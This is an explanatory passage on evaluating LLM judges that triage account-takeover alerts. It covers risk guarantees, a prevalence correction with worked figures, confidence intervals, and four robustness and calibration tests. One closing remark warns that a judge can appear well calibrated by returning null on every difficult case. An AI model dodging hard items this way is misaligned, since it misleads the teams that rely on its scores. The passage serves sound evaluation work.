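It is also important to check whether a guarantee's limit applies only to accepted cases or to all cases. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) limits the expected loss, which is the average harm from acting on bad outputs across all cases, including those the system withholds. In the strict row above, four errors are 4% of the 100 accepted alerts but only 1% of all 400. Both measures are legitimate, but a 5% limit is much weaker when it applies to all cases.

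The guarantee no longer holds if the judge, the task or the kind of case changes. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, and the old thresholds still kept errors within the limit, although many of the pages had changed. This suggests that the thresholds can remain valid when search results change, but a new model version or a new method of stealing accounts would require fresh labelled cases.

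### Correcting the share of flagged cases

Teams often report the share of cases that a judge flagged as if it were the share with the problem. The two can differ widely, because a judge misses some real cases and flags some harmless ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that dates from 1978:

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

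Sensitivity is the share of real takeovers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless logins that it leaves alone. If the judge flags 30% of alerts, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the estimated true rate is:

(0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%

Of 1,000 alerts, about 143 would be takeovers, and the judge would flag 129 of them. It would also flag 171 of the 857 harmless logins, so more than half of its 300 flags would be false alarms. The correction estimates the number of takeovers but doesn't identify which alerts they are.

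The result is often less certain than it looks, because the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled cases. Suppose the team measured them on 100 takeovers and 100 harmless logins, then ran the judge on 10,000 new alerts. The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 3% to 23%.

Running the judge on more unlabelled alerts would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Labelling 1,000 harmless logins instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 11–18%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using it to decide which kind of case needs more labels.

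The correction still works if takeovers become more or less common, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If attackers change their methods, sensitivity may fall, and a correction that uses the old figure will be wrong. Sometimes a wrong figure leads to an impossible result. With a specificity of 0.8, the judge should flag about 20% of alerts even if none are takeovers. If it flags only 15%, the estimated share of takeovers is negative, and unless the sample is very small, the measured specificity does not apply to this queue.

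### Four tests of the judge

A team can run four tests on its own alerts without access to the model's internals. The judge's output can vary between identical requests, so the team should first rerun some unchanged alerts and measure how much the probability changes.

The first test deletes the decisive evidence. The team takes alerts with high scores, removes every line the judge quoted, and runs the judge again. For comparison, it also runs the judge on a copy with the same number of unquoted lines removed, and on a copy with the deleted values replaced by "lookup failed", since a judge may detect an explicit failure more easily than a gap. It counts against the judge if the probability stays about the same without the quoted lines, or if the new record still mentions the deleted facts.

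*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) applies a similar test to judges that check whether a document relies on outdated clauses. The judges consult a record of which clauses have newer versions. The researchers remove 25% or 50% of the record's links or add 10% false ones, and compare the judges with a simple program that looks up the same record. A security team can make the same kind of comparison by running a few fixed rules, such as "new country and unrecognised device means high", on the altered alerts. If the judge does no better than the rules, there is little reason to pay for it.

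For the second test, the team changes a label that should not matter, such as the ticket number or the name of the office that sent the alert. "Contractor" is a less clear choice, because contractors' accounts might be stolen more often. The team should average the absolute changes in probability, since increases and decreases could otherwise cancel out. If identical requests differ by 0.03 on average and a new ticket number changes the probability by 0.12, the judge fails. The failure is worse if the rationale doesn't mention the ticket number.

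The third test compares scores with and without the rationale field, keeping the rest of the prompt and schema the same. It needs alerts with known outcomes, because a change in the scores could be an improvement. If the Brier score is worse with the rationale, writing a reason makes the judge less accurate. If the scores change but the Brier score does not, the field moves alerts up and down the queue without making the probabilities more accurate overall. Either result counts against using the rationale to justify the score. The team could still use a separate call to write an explanation for the analyst, but it should not present that explanation as the reason for the score.

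The last test compares the probabilities with outcomes, using a random sample from the whole queue. If 60 of 100 alerts scored 0.80 turn out to be takeovers, the judge is overconfident, because a true rate of 80% would almost never produce so few. A fitted calibration map might correct this.

The problem is more serious if the judge's Brier score, even after correction on separate labelled alerts, is no better than the score from always answering with the overall takeover rate, because the judge then adds no useful information to the queue.

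The sample should include alerts for which the judge returned null, and the team should report how often this happens, because a judge can look well calibrated by declining every difficult case. If most of the sampled null alerts had all the essential evidence, the judge is returning null for alerts it could have scored.
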